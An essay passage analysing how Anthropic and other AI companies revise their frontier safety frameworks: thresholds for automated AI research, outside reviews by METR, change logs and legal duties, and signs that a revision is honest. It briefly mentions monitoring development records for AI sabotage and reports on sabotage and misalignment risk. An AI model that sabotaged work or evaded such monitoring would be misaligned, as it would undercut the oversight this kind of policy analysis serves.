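That threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if, among other conditions, the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher.

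METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read both versions and calculated from figures in the private one that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had crossed it.

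On 10 November, in a document for investors ahead of a planned sale of shares, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the relevant paragraph with two earlier versions. In the first, from October, the company warned that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards. In the second, a week later, it added that this had happened in the past. Zinner found no separate announcement of the November change on the company's news or policy pages.

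This is roughly what one would expect from Karnofsky's argument. The new threshold is close to the old higher one, which would have required Anthropic to pause or to reach a level of security it did not think it could achieve. Nine months after dropping that requirement, the company declared, based on a forecast, that it had met the new threshold. Under the old policy, it might have found a reason to wait.

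But this is a single case, and Anthropic had another reason to be candid in the document for investors, since shareholders can sue a company that misleads them. The public August report was also more reassuring than the private one, so milder consequences alone did not lead Anthropic to tell the public everything.

Anthropic's plans at this threshold include keeping central records of all critical AI development, searching those records for signs of sabotage, and having outsiders review its Risk Reports. The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development in one case, when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will usually have to judge for itself whether its lead is clear enough to require the delay.

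On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco 2026). Its chief executive also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). The policy does not appear to have required either step. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at a significant cost, though he may not count six weeks as extended.

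The episode weakens the claim that a company will never stop without a binding commitment. It doesn't help outsiders judge whether Anthropic stopped early enough, because the company had not said beforehand what would make it stop.

### Twelve companies and few change logs

Anthropic's revisions are comparatively easy to follow. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in older industries, such as whether the company says how much risk it will accept. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

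They also tabulated changes that xAI and Google DeepMind had made between versions, and concluded that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening without change logs.

Google DeepMind's changes to its testing schedule show the difficulty. In its first framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) and after every three months of progress in further training. The February 2025 version said only that the company would test its most powerful models regularly. Its researchers may have found that computing power is a poor guide to when dangerous abilities appear, so that a fixed schedule could waste effort or miss a sudden jump. The company may also have wanted to avoid missing its own deadlines. Someone comparing the two versions can see that the numbers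 were removed but can't tell which explanation is right.

Scoring each version of a safety framework does not let outsiders tell learning from weakening, because a company could raise its total score by adding three well-described procedures while dropping its one hard limit.

Stelling and colleagues distinguish between using frameworks for learning and using them for accountability. A company using its framework to learn should change it whenever it discovers a better test or a badly placed threshold, and a document that never changed would be worrying. Outsiders who want to hold the company to account need the wording that applied on the day it released a model and the reason for any later change. A good change log serves both purposes, because the next safety team will also want to know why earlier rules were dropped.

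### Comparisons, archives and legal duties

Anthropic lists past versions of its safety framework online with dated notes and, for most of the recent ones, a redline that marks every change from the previous text. The list published in May (Anthropic, 2026) included a redline for each of the small updates after version 3.0 but none for version 3.0 itself. Anthropic called that version a comprehensive rewrite, and a redline of a rewrite might not have helped much. Readers still had to rely on Anthropic's explanation or on people such as Williams and Freund, who compared the texts.

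The notes are useful when they connect a failure to a change in the rules. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. It then extended the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, so that staff would not rush the tests. A critic can fairly ask why a three-day delay called for three extra months only because Anthropic disclosed both facts.

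Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) similarly keeps the text of goals that the company has completed or substantially modified. One goal, set in February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027, was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched or beat everyone in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. The archive preserves the goal's full wording, the company's moderate confidence that it would succeed, and the date Anthropic says it did, 6 October 2026. Readers can therefore tell that Anthropic did not quietly make the goal easier, but the company itself judged whether it had succeeded.

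Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record what changed. It does not promise advance notice or an explanation, although it usually gives a reason.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That rule does not require the developer to list the differences or keep the old version online.

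The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for more detail. Companies that sign it must give each update a version number, a date and a change log that explains how and why they changed the framework. They must show the full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming it. The public may see only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to deal with the risks.

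A regulator can use these rules to demand an explanation, but neither set requires a company to explain a change before making it. The rules also may not cover every important document. Anthropic, for example, has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations. If it loosens its voluntary policy without changing that framework, the duty to justify changes under California law may not apply.

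### Signs of honest revision

A sign of honesty helps outsiders judge a revision only if honest companies show it more often than companies that are weakening their rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all revisions are honest, and that companies publish reasons for 80% of the honest ones and 60% of the others. Published reasons then raise the chance that a revision is honest only from 50% to 57%. If 30% of honest revisions and 5% of the others require the company to give up something substantial, seeing it do so raises the chance from 50% to 86%.

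A company's reasons for changing a rule are more convincing when it gives them before the rule binds. Anthropic can claim to have done this with the pause commitment, since it had not declared that any model had reached the higher levels. The claim is weaker for the lower threshold for automated research. Two weeks before version 3.0 removed that threshold, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. However, Anthropic had just published a report on the model's sabotage risk, which covered some of the same ground as the written case it would have had to make if the model had crossed the threshold.

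The timing of version 2.2 was worse. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, and activated level 3 for the first time that month. Karnofsky says that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant and that the strictest reading was unrealistic. That may be true, but an outsider would see much the same events if the company had been unable to meet the standard.

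So far, independent reviewers have examined Anthropic's findings more than its policy changes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR (2026) wrote an updated review, kept the original public and explained how the two differed, which is a better record of amendments than most companies keep for their own policies.

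Reviewers' freedom to publish has varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed their work, though it did neither. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that evaluators found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. Readers therefore have to take more on trust, but METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic.

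No outside body has played the same role for a change to the rules. The Long-Term Benefit Trust comes closest, but it does not publish its advice. A reviewer could compare the latest test results with the old and new thresholds and say whether any existing model would have crossed the old one but not the new one. For the weapons threshold, outsiders would learn more from that finding than from the company's one-sentence explanation.

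Changes in both directions are easier to observe. Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its policy. It now reports on some unreleased models, and since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, though it had not done so by August. But most of the loosening concerns what Anthropic must do before it trains or releases a model, while most of the tightening concerns what it must publish and who may check it. A company that wanted fewer constraints could make the same exchange, because having to publish a report restricts it less than having to delay a model. Counting changes in each direction is therefore a poor test unless the tighter rules add about as much constraint as the looser ones remove.

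The best of these signs is probably that a change hurts the company making it, which is truer of Anthropic's corrected findings than of its revised commitments. In August the company disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had been off for contractors for eleven months. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with its models in that period. Staff found no clear misuse, but Anthropic changed its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low. It could have expected only bad publicity, so the correction is good evidence that somebody there was trying to get the answer right.

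Dropping the pause commitment, by contrast, spared Anthropic a potentially enormous expense. The company lost some people's trust, but it would also have lost that trust if it were merely escaping an inconvenient promise. The November delay was costly and counts in favour of the company's intentions, but it came nine months later, so nobody could have used it to judge the revision in February.

A company can also choose to give something up when it changes a rule, much as some formal models of commitment require of people who break one. Anthropic could have kept to the old policy for six months after announcing the new one, or held back its next model until an outside reviewer had reported on the change. Either delay would lose some time for a company that had honestly concluded its rule was wrong, but would remove most of the benefit for a company that changed the rule to release a particular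 model the rule would have blocked.
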